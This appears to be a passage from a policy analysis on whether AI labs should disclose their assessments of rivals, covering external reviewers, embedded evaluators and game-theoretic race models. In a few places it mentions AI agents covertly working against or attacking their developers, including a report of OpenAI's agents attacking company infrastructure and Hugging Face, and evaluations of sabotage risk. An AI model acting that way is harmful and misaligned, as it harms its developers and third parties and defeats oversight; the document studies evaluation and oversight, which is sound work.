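Karnofsky thought that triggering the older policy's requirement to pause could badly damage the company for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards would be ready in time, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He expects Risk Reports to be more honest because they only have to describe the level of risk, and a bad finding no longer brings an excessive penalty.

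Appendix A may bring some of that pressure back, because the duty to delay in the lead scenario gives Anthropic's staff a reason to conclude that rivals are close. Karnofsky does not say this, but it follows from his account of the older policy. Publishing the assessments would let outsiders look for the effects of this pressure, though it would not remove the pressure itself.

His experience also suggests that writing for the public can improve an analysis. He worked on Anthropic's May 2025 public report about its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and found that collecting everything in one place made it much easier for the company to see its biggest weaknesses. When colleagues later proposed changes to a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. A lab that had to explain publicly how its view of a competitor justified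 a release might be similarly reluctant to rely on a rumour.

Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake for Anthropic to give the impression that it would pause alone. He describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer make a good case that risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a company pausing in this zone would look over-alarmist, and that some competitors not far behind, which he declines to name, would treat the pause as an opportunity.

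He also defends the loose wording of Anthropic's commitments about competitors. He writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know the state of its rivals' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even their capabilities, especially those of models still in training or internal use. He argues that a promise to pause unless it had positive evidence about rivals could commit Anthropic to a very damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

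A supporter of publication could accept all of this, because explaining a judgment does not commit a lab to a pause. If rivals are as hard to assess as Karnofsky says, readers need to know how little evidence supports the assessments a lab relies on.

A 2023 proposal by METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, is a precedent for labs explaining a decision to continue. It included an escape clause for a lab that believed other developers posed unacceptable risks and had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The lab could continue, but it should tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR did not list the public among those to be told. Karnofsky would now tone down the language about danger because he thinks it underestimated the grey zone.

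### Four things a lab could publish

"Publishing an assessment" can mean publishing the conclusion, the lab's confidence in it, the evidence, or the effect on a decision. Suppose a lab releases a model in March with this statement:

"We think there is a 70% chance that a competitor will have a comparable model by the end of June, based on its benchmark scores and what two of its customers told us. Without this judgment, we would have waited until August."

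| Published | Words in the statement | What a reader learns | What the lab gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | "a comparable model by the end of June" | The lab thinks a rival is about three months behind | Roughly where the lab itself stands |
| Confidence | "70%" | The lab sees a 30% chance that it is wrong | A number that critics can score |
| Evidence | "benchmark scores" and "two of its customers" | Part of the case is open to checking and part is hearsay | That customers have been talking |
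| Effect on the decision | "we would have waited until August" | The judgment brought the release forward by five months | That it released before it would otherwise have thought wise |

The fourth sentence matters most for accountability. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the lab's view of its rival changed anything. If the lab would have released in March regardless, an error about the rival did no harm. The sentence exposes no source, but lawyers might resist it because it amounts to an admission about the lab's safeguards.

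The evidence is the most dangerous part of an assessment to publish, for the reasons that supporters of confidentiality give. Instead of publishing it, a lab could write "benchmark scores and private information", which would still warn readers that they could check only part of the case. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) takes a similar approach to models in internal use. It weighs the benefits and limitations of disclosure separately for each category of information, and suggests that developers could apply its framework to both public documents and private reports required by regulation.

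Labs already publish some of these parts. Karnofsky says it seems clear to him that there are competitors who would exploit a pause, and he explains how this conclusion affects his view of unilateral pauses. But he names no competitors and gives little evidence, so no company can answer him.

Anthropic gave evidence for one claim about other developers in its February 2026 Risk Report. It wrote that widely known "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get around a model's refusals across many questions, work on most current models unless filters like Anthropic's protect them. It cited three pieces of research as examples, including one of its own. The other two date from June 2023 and April 2024, so readers could see that they were old evidence for a claim about models in 2026. Outsiders could not have raised that objection if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

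### When the claim suits the lab

A lab often gains by making its rivals look reckless, which makes its own products seem safer to customers and regulators, or close behind, which gives it an excuse not to wait. Publishing an assessment of a rival does not make the assessment credible, and it could easily become one more accusation between competitors.

Suppose a reader thinks a rival is equally likely to be close or far behind. A disinterested observer might report "close" 90% of the time when the rival is close and 20% of the time when it is far behind. That report should raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the rival is close from 50% to 82%. A lab that wants to avoid a delay might say "close" 95% of the time when the rival is close and 80% of the time when it is far behind, so its statement should raise the estimate only to 54%. Publication helps to the extent that fear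 of later embarrassment makes the lab say "close" less often when the rival is far behind. That fear may be weak if the lab expects nobody to find out when the rival's model was ready.

A lab is easier to believe when its statement hurts its own interests. Readers had good reason to believe Anthropic about the failure reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, because a company gains little by inventing such a failure. Under a policy like Anthropic's, a statement that no rival was within a year of a highly capable model would also hurt the lab, which would then have to delay. But a company selling shares might want investors to hear that it had a long lead.

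A lab could also publish selectively, reporting that a rival was close but staying silent when it found the rival far behind. To prevent this, the lab would have to publish on a fixed schedule or whenever a decision depended on its assessment, and outsiders would still need a way to verify that it had.

### Letting competitors use the model

Another proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a lab that deployed a model internally to let researchers at other labs run it too, without giving them the weights. OpenAI's researchers, for example, could test Anthropic's Model 2 instead of guessing from Anthropic's products how good it was. They would still learn little about how Anthropic protected the weights or what it planned to train next.

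The proposal's author is mainly concerned with incentives. Imagine that Google DeepMind leads in models for science and Anthropic leads in models for coding. Today, Anthropic could use its coding model to speed up its own research and build a better science model than DeepMind's. If DeepMind could use the same coding model, Anthropic would lose that advantage, while DeepMind would keep its own, such as better scientific data. DeepMind might then win in science with Anthropic's help. Each lab would therefore rather spend its money elsewhere and let someone else pay for frontier coding models, so the author expects labs to invest much less in the capabilities that automate AI research.

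The author admits that the first effect would probably be faster progress overall, because labs that had fallen behind could compete again. More labs near the front would also make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. Anthropic would probably be less likely to hold a lead, since competitors could use its best model to catch up. The expected fall in investment might also be small, because coding models earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so labs would still want to build them.

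Labs could also evade the rule by serving competitors a weakened model or charging so much that nobody used it. Regulators would have to detect this and decide which companies were entitled to access. The author doubts that the US government has the technical capacity to verify compliance with rules about internal models. If the rule covered only American labs, Chinese developers could keep automating their research while the Americans gave up some of their lead.

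Internal model transparency is a modest proposal compared with the "total research transparency" in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's programme for handling superintelligence. Under Plan A, labs would immediately disclose every algorithmic innovation to everyone. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal between the United States and China. Internal model transparency could begin without such a deal, and labs would share a finished model but not the methods behind it.

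The author would also consider giving access to trusted outside investigators such as METR, who could look for dangers that the developer had missed. *Model access for third parties* makes a related case for giving outsiders, including safety researchers, models as good as those that labs use internally. It estimates that public models probably lag the best internal ones by three to six months. As AI speeds up research, the advantage of having the internal model during that lag might grow from a factor of two to a factor of 60.

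## The case for disclosure to independent reviewers or governments only

A lab could show its full assessment of a rival to a trusted outside body, which would tell the public whether the assessment is sound. The reviewer might read that a competitor is about three months behind, see which customers said so, and publish only that the lab's evidence supports its decision not to delay. This would keep the lab's sources secret while giving the public an independent check on the lab's claims.

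In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic similarly says it is letting outsiders in because it wants to answer publicly for its decisions without publishing everything behind them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over many banks, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in.

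### Three possible recipients

A contracted reviewer reads a lab's written analysis, asks questions about it and comments in public. The reviewer mostly sees what the lab chose to write down.

An evaluator embedded in several labs works on site at each, with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss dangers that arise during internal use or depend on a company's procedures. Labs also form their judgments of rivals internally, so an embedded evaluator might see how a rumour about a rival came to be used as a reason to release a model.

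Government institutes already receive some unreleased models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with private evaluators, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model. An institute that held early models from two competitors could compare them directly, but it would not know when either company planned its next release or how well each protected its model weights.

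| Recipient | Access | Independence | Power to act | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted reviewer | Written analysis and answers to questions | The lab chooses it and may pay it | Public criticism | Lowest, with few people and one lab's secrets |
| Evaluator embedded in several labs | Staff, internal systems and unreleased models | Each lab chooses it and sets its terms | Public criticism, with more evidence behind it | Higher, because one organisation holds competitors' secrets |
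| Government institute | Whatever labs volunteer, or more if the law requires it | Independent of the labs but not of politics | Orders and penalties, if the law provides them | High, because foreign spies would have an obvious target |

### External review under Anthropic's policy

Under section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove so much that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, and that review may be private.

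It is unclear whether Anthropic's November determination on automated research makes review mandatory. The determination did not extend to Mythos 5.2, so a report covering only released models might not qualify. thezvi noted that, as of the August report, the Trust had not used its power to request a review. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

Anthropic looks for reviewers with experience testing for dangerous capabilities who know how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the work and their superiors can't have one either, or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic consults its Board on the choice and needs the Trust's approval. It does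 not require reviewers to know anything about its competitors.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the Board and the Trust do, after management has approved it. Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers, but every section must go to at least one of them. It can withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, so it cannot withhold material just because it fears a leak. A reviewer should therefore see almost all of any competitive landscape analysis, except perhaps a tip that a customer gave in confidence.

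Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the information is adequate, how strong the reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees and how to reduce the risks. The reviewer also says whether the redactions fairly balance Anthropic's interests with the public's. The reviewer must not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about how Anthropic treated it.

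All this applies only to what Anthropic puts in a Risk Report, so a judgment about a rival that is left out of the report is not reviewed either. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check is unlikely to help, because Appendix A sets no procedure for judging rivals.

### METR's review of the February 2026 report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what a contracted reviewer can find. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR lists the non-public material behind its review, including an internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, the questions in a staff survey, and details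 of follow-up conversations with respondents.

The argument relied mostly on the survey, because most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

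Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly said this. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review but dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

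METR also criticised the decision to follow up only with employees whose survey answers implied more risk, since they may be more reassuring in conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also objected to Anthropic's main argument, which tried to rule out full automation of AI research, because AI could speed research up dramatically while people still chose its direction.

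METR concluded that the evidence in the report did not adequately support Anthropic's view that the risk was very low, and that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It still agreed because its own tests suggested the same thing, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

A reviewer could find the same kinds of fault in a rival assessment. If a lab asks 16 analysts whether a competitor is close and then questions only those who say no, it will probably end up with too many who say yes. But METR could fall back on public experience with Opus 4.6, and a reviewer has no such experience when the competitor's model is unreleased or unfinished.

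The review also took 52 days, from 6 March, when METR began, to 27 April, when it gave Anthropic its final versions. If two labs are three months apart, a review that long lasts more than half the gap.

### Why one lab's files are not enough

A reviewer inside one lab can test the lab's reasoning about a rival but can't check it against the rival's internal information. Suppose a lab's analysts estimate that a competitor is three months behind, based on benchmark scores and a customer's remark. The reviewer might discover that the analysts ignored contrary evidence, or that they wrote twelve months in an earlier draft. But if all the evidence in the lab's file points to three months, the reviewer will call the estimate reasonable, even if the competitor's own schedule puts it eleven months behind.

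METR encountered an assumption of this kind earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's analysis of whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, including sabotage of research at other AI developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's case would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude at scale with less thorough safeguards, and recommends that Anthropic state its assumption that none does. Anthropic's records might show how much another developer uses Claude, but they would show little about how well that developer monitors it.

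Even a lab's claims about itself can be hard to verify. After its first such review, in 2025, METR wrote that it often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith. METR added that its own methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the process.

Access to both labs would help a reviewer check one lab's assessment of the other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined the risk of agents acting against their developers' wishes, not how far apart the companies were, but it shows that four competitors will cooperate with one evaluator.

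However, a reviewer that works in two labs may not be free to compare them. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. METR's team at Anthropic also works separately from other METR staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These precautions make leaks less likely, but METR could end up with the relevant information from both labs and nobody allowed to combine it. To make the comparison possible, both labs would have to let the same people use both sets of files.

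Even then, a verdict can reveal information about a competitor. If a lab claims that a competitor is within six months of catching up and the joint team says this is wrong, the lab learns that it probably has longer than it thought. The team would need a way to check the claim without revealing so much, and would have to avoid unlawfully passing information between competitors.

A government can go further if the law lets it demand documents from both companies. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission such a power over developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also compel companies to produce documents. It has opened an industry-wide probe into AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Neither body could easily force a Chinese developer to hand over its plans, so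 a claim about a Chinese rival would remain hard to check.

### What the labs had put into practice by December 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, as the first step in his plan to slow the pace of AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 29 September, leading labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing".

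Anthropic moved first, naming Accenture as an embedded evaluator on 18 September and announcing on 15 October that METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review of the February report.

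In September, OpenAI set out its terms for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Lab | Evaluator | Announced subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
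| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model tests, alignment and safeguards |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring |
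| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Training runs, studied through the models' internal workings |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than Anthropic's with METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo has four months, but OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to, a restriction criticised in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

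Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. The restriction would matter a good deal for assessments of rivals, because a competitor's progress is more likely to come up in staff chat than in the record of a training run.

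None of these announced mandates mentions claims about competitors. Only METR's mandate at Anthropic looks broad enough to include them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that embedded evaluators can verify whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. One of those commitments is the duty to delay while in the lead, and an evaluator verifying it would have to ask what Anthropic believed about its rivals, and why.

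A lab could explicitly include its assessments of rivals in the reviewers' mandate. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The proposal is meant for claims about a developer's own models, but a lab could add a claim about rivals, such as "At least one competitor will have a comparable model within six months."

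### Reviewers who need the lab's permission

The labs choose their evaluators and decide what they see, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Some evaluators also have business ties to the labs. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

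Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

METR's record is the best reply. It published its finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate when Anthropic could have blocked the review, and Anthropic redacted nothing. An evaluator's value also rests mostly on its reputation for candour. But one critical review from one nonprofit doesn't show that other reviewers would be as frank, or that a lab would accept a finding that delayed it by five months.

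Even a reviewer willing to challenge a lab can't examine its assessments of rivals if the lab keeps them out of the mandate. Evaluators can at least disclose such an omission, and METR has promised to describe the scope and limits of its work at Anthropic. Mandatory audits would go further by taking the choice away from the lab. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for such audits in several states.

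### Governments with other aims

A government might use a rival assessment for purposes unrelated to safety. Axios quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If an American lab told officials that it was twelve months ahead of every competitor and planned to hold back a model for five months to finish its safeguards, officials who share Bessent's view might press it to release the model at once. Other officials might use the assessment in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over its safety record, and a company facing such a lawsuit will be careful about what it writes down for the state.

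Legislators could reduce these risks by giving the assessments only to a technical institute and barring other agencies from using them. A lab could also omit its sources. These protections would depend on officials' willingness to respect them, and would be weakest when the information mattered most to national security.

Excluding governments can also leave mistaken assessments uncorrected. If two labs each believe the other is three months from a highly capable model, when both are nine months away, each could be cutting its safety work because of this belief. A reviewer at either company might find that company's estimate reasonable. A government institute with both labs' assessments could see that both were wrong, and might be able to tell them so.

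## Whether knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

The institute in that example has good news for both labs, which would probably calm them. In another year it might find that two labs are level, and each might respond by skipping a month of testing. Whether disclosure makes a race safer depends on how labs react to each kind of news. Researchers have studied this with formal models since at least 2013. Their conclusions differ, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much luck matters and how badly each side wants the other to lose.

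### A race that the better performer always wins

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in AI & Society in 2016). In the two-lab version, each lab has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each lab then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its performance is x − s. The lab with the higher performance builds its AI first, and the other never finishes. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

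A lab values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If its rival wins safely, the lab gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The lab doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers the rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose one lab is ahead by d and both know it. If the leader chooses safety s, the other lab can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. To overtake, the other lab has to choose a safety level just below s − d, and winning that way is worth just under s − d. Overtaking therefore pays only if

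s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > d/e.

The leader can take precautions up to d/e without provoking its rival, but it loses the race if it takes more. It therefore chooses s = d/e, or s = 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, where d is the leader's advantage over the runner-up.

With e = 0.5, a leader who is ahead by 0.1 can afford a safety level of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader tried 0.3 instead, its rival would overtake, because the rival's payoff would be almost 0.2 from overtaking and only 0.15 from waiting. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

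In the earlier example, Anthropic needed five months to finish its safeguards. Suppose its rival would need five months too, and each month of work adds 0.2 to safety, so a three-month lead is worth 0.6. At e = 0.5, Anthropic can finish all five months of work. The rival could beat it only by doing less than two months of safety work, which would leave the rival with a less than 40% chance of avoiding disaster. That is worth less to the rival than the 0.5 it gets by letting Anthropic win. At e = 1, the rival gains nothing by letting Anthropic win, so with the same lead Anthropic has to stop after three months and accept a 40% chance of disaster.

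### The same race without the information

Now suppose each lab knows its own capability but not its rival's. If a lab cuts safety slightly, it wins slightly more often, but it also causes more disasters in the races it would have won anyway. For two labs, these effects balance at s = x/(1 + e), again with a maximum of 1. Stronger labs take more precautions because they are more likely to be ahead.

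The table shows what a leader with a capability of 0.9 does when e = 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.

| Rival's capability | Lead | Chance of disaster if neither knows the other's capability | Chance of disaster if both know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

Disclosure doubles the chance of disaster when the rival's capability is 0.8 and halves it when the rival's capability is 0.5. With these settings, disclosure lowers the chance of disaster whenever the gap is more than a third of the leader's capability, which happens in two thirds of races. Averaged over all possible pairs of labs, disclosure lowers the chance of disaster from about 56% to 42%.

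The comparison reverses if capabilities range up to 2, which makes capability matter more and cutting corners matter less. The average chance of disaster is then about 19% without disclosure and 23% with it. In that race, a lab with a capability above 1.5 takes every precaution if it knows nothing about its rival, so disclosure can't make it safer but can frighten it into taking less care. Higher enmity also weakens the case for disclosure. At e = 1, the average chance of disaster is 33% without disclosure and 42% with it.

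Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know about each other, but their formulas support a weaker claim. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that public information can be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. In the two-lab race with enmity e = 0.5, disclosure is safer until the range of capabilities reaches about 1.67.

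In the model, the race is safest when labs don't know even their own capabilities. At e = 0.5, this ignorance removes the danger altogether in both races above. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. A lab that can test its own models every week can't be this ignorant, so the useful comparison is between labs that know only their own position and labs that also know their rivals'.

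### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the better performer always wins. Their article, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is about states racing to build a dangerous military technology, but the payoffs are the same as before. The lab with the better performance now wins with probability

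1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance after each side has chosen its safety. The parameter m is the race's decisiveness. At m = 0 the winner is decided by a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the race turns into the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

The effect of luck is clearest when two labs are exactly level. Without luck, d = 0, so neither lab takes any precautions and a disaster is certain. With luck, a lab that gives up a small amount of safety raises its chance of winning by m/4 times that amount, and winning rather than losing is worth e × s to it. But it also adds danger to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain equals the added danger when (m/4) × e × s = 1/2, so each lab chooses s = 2/(m × e), up to a maximum of 1. The results for e = 0.5 are as follows.

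| Decisiveness m | Chance that a lab with a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Safety chosen by level labs | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 8 | 69% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.2 | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A close race is therefore much less dangerous if small advantages seldom decide who wins. Cutting corners still makes a lab more likely to cause a disaster, but adds little to its chance of winning.

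The case for disclosure depends on how much luck affects the race. When labs know each other's positions, most of the danger comes from close races, and labs in those races become more careful as luck matters more. When labs don't know each other's positions, most of the danger comes from weak labs that gamble without knowing how far behind they are. More luck also makes these labs more cautious, but more gradually, and it makes a reckless laggard more likely to win. Disclosure can persuade such a laggard that gambling is pointless. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information when m was above 6 and safer when it was below. At m = 6, a lab with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

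Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which losers can cause harm. Suppose the winner's precautions account for 70% of overall safety and the loser's for 30%. If the winner chooses 0.8 and the loser 0.3, overall safety is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the chance of disaster is 35%, compared with 20% if only the winner's precautions mattered. Each side also has less reason to be careful, because it gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. They found that harm from losers raised the risk whether information was public, private or absent, so it isn't by itself an argument for disclosure, and their case for disclosure depends instead on the role of luck.

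The assumption that losers can cause harm fits AI labs well, since an AI model can do damage long before anyone wins the race. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked parts of the company's own infrastructure and then Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but his account draws on OpenAI's own disclosures.

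Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it publicly showed that the United States was slightly behind. The Americans hurried their own satellite programme, and a launch failed that December. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and avoided a race with its rivals. Most states don't try to build nuclear weapons because they know they are far behind. During the supposed missile gap of the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed they were well behind. All four cases fit the theory, but they differ in many ways other than what each side knew. The satellite race also carried little of the shared danger that the model is about.

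### How decisive the race between AI labs is

The answer depends on m and e, neither of which has been measured for AI labs. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is higher when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and when researchers can predict their own progress. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the American government could accurately forecast how long the work would take and became much more willing to take risks.

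In 2023 they treated advanced AI as an early-stage technology, warned that hype about language models might add to the danger, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. On that view m was low, which favoured disclosure. The leading labs now improve a method they know well and release new models every few months, and Anthropic has concluded that its development is accelerating. By the same criteria, m is probably higher now, so the argument for disclosure is weaker.

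A lab that loses by a month today can still sell its model and try again with the next one, which keeps enmity well below 1 for most releases. Enmity would rise if labs came to believe that the first company to automate AI research would stay ahead for good. They would then also have more reason to cut corners if they learned that a competitor was close. The case for keeping a narrow gap confidential is therefore strongest for the highly capable models in Anthropic's policy and much weaker for an ordinary product release.

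### When only one lab learns something

Both models compare a race in which neither lab knows the other's position with one in which both do. Publishing an assessment of a rival changes less, because the lab that publishes it already has the estimate and has already acted on it. Only its competitors learn anything new. Suppose Anthropic privately believes that a competitor is three months behind and has shortened its testing for that reason. Publication won't make Anthropic take more risks, but it might affect the competitor, which learns where it stands.

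How the competitor reacts depends on what it believed before. If it thought it was a year behind and had given up, news of a smaller gap might bring it back into the race. If it thought it was level, it would learn that overtaking will be harder. If it already knew the size of the gap, nothing changes. After Amodei's remarks about the leading American companies, news that one lab was a year ahead of another would surprise people at both much more than news of a three-month gap.

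The models also assume that the information is true. A published assessment can be wrong, and a lab that wrongly believes a rival is close will cut its precautions needlessly. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and others that overestimating a rival leads to overinvestment in capability and so to more risk. Fear of the German bomb programme had this effect on the Manhattan Project.

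Emery-Xu and colleagues fix the information in their model in advance, so nobody chooses what to reveal. They list voluntary disclosure as a subject for later research. A lab would presumably publish an assessment when it expected to gain from a rival's reaction, and the averages above don't account for that.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

A lab may care more about whether a competitor has slowed down than about how capable the competitor's model is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, examines this with two firms whose research increases the risk of a disaster that would leave both with nothing. The risk grows as their technology advances. Each firm would stop if it were sure that the other would too, but its rival might be a type that never stops.

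In the paper, trust is how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational and would stop in return. Transparency is how fast news of a stop reaches the other firm. If trust is low, both firms race until the disaster happens. If trust is moderate, they may both stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. If trust is high, a firm is willing to stop first and wait for its rival to follow.

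Faster news about a rival can make it harder for firms to stop together. Clark explains that a firm that will quickly find out whether its rival has stopped has less reason to commit to stopping at the same moment. It can race a little longer, check, and stop second. Each firm would rather do that, so an arrangement to stop together fails. If news travels faster still, stopping first becomes attractive, because a rational rival will respond before the firm has lost much. In one example in *Racing to Ruin*, with trust set at 0.09, a joint stop becomes impossible once transparency passes about 0.43, but stopping first doesn't become worthwhile until transparency reaches about 1.79. Between those values, both firms race to disaster, although they know more about each other than they would at the lower levels of transparency where a joint stop is possible.

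These numbers come from a stylised model and have no obvious equivalent in days or weeks. In practice, a slow or partial disclosure regime could be worse than none if labs trust each other only moderately. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports are slow for such a fast-moving industry. A public announcement is much faster. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run until January, competitors knew the same day and could decide whether to follow, although they had to take his word that the run hadn't started.

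In the model, when news is immediate and trust is above the level needed for a firm to stop first, doubling trust cuts the upper limit on the chance of ruin by three quarters. A lab that publishes accusations about its rivals' intentions might make news travel faster but also lower trust, and the loss of trust could easily matter more.

### What people did in a simulated race

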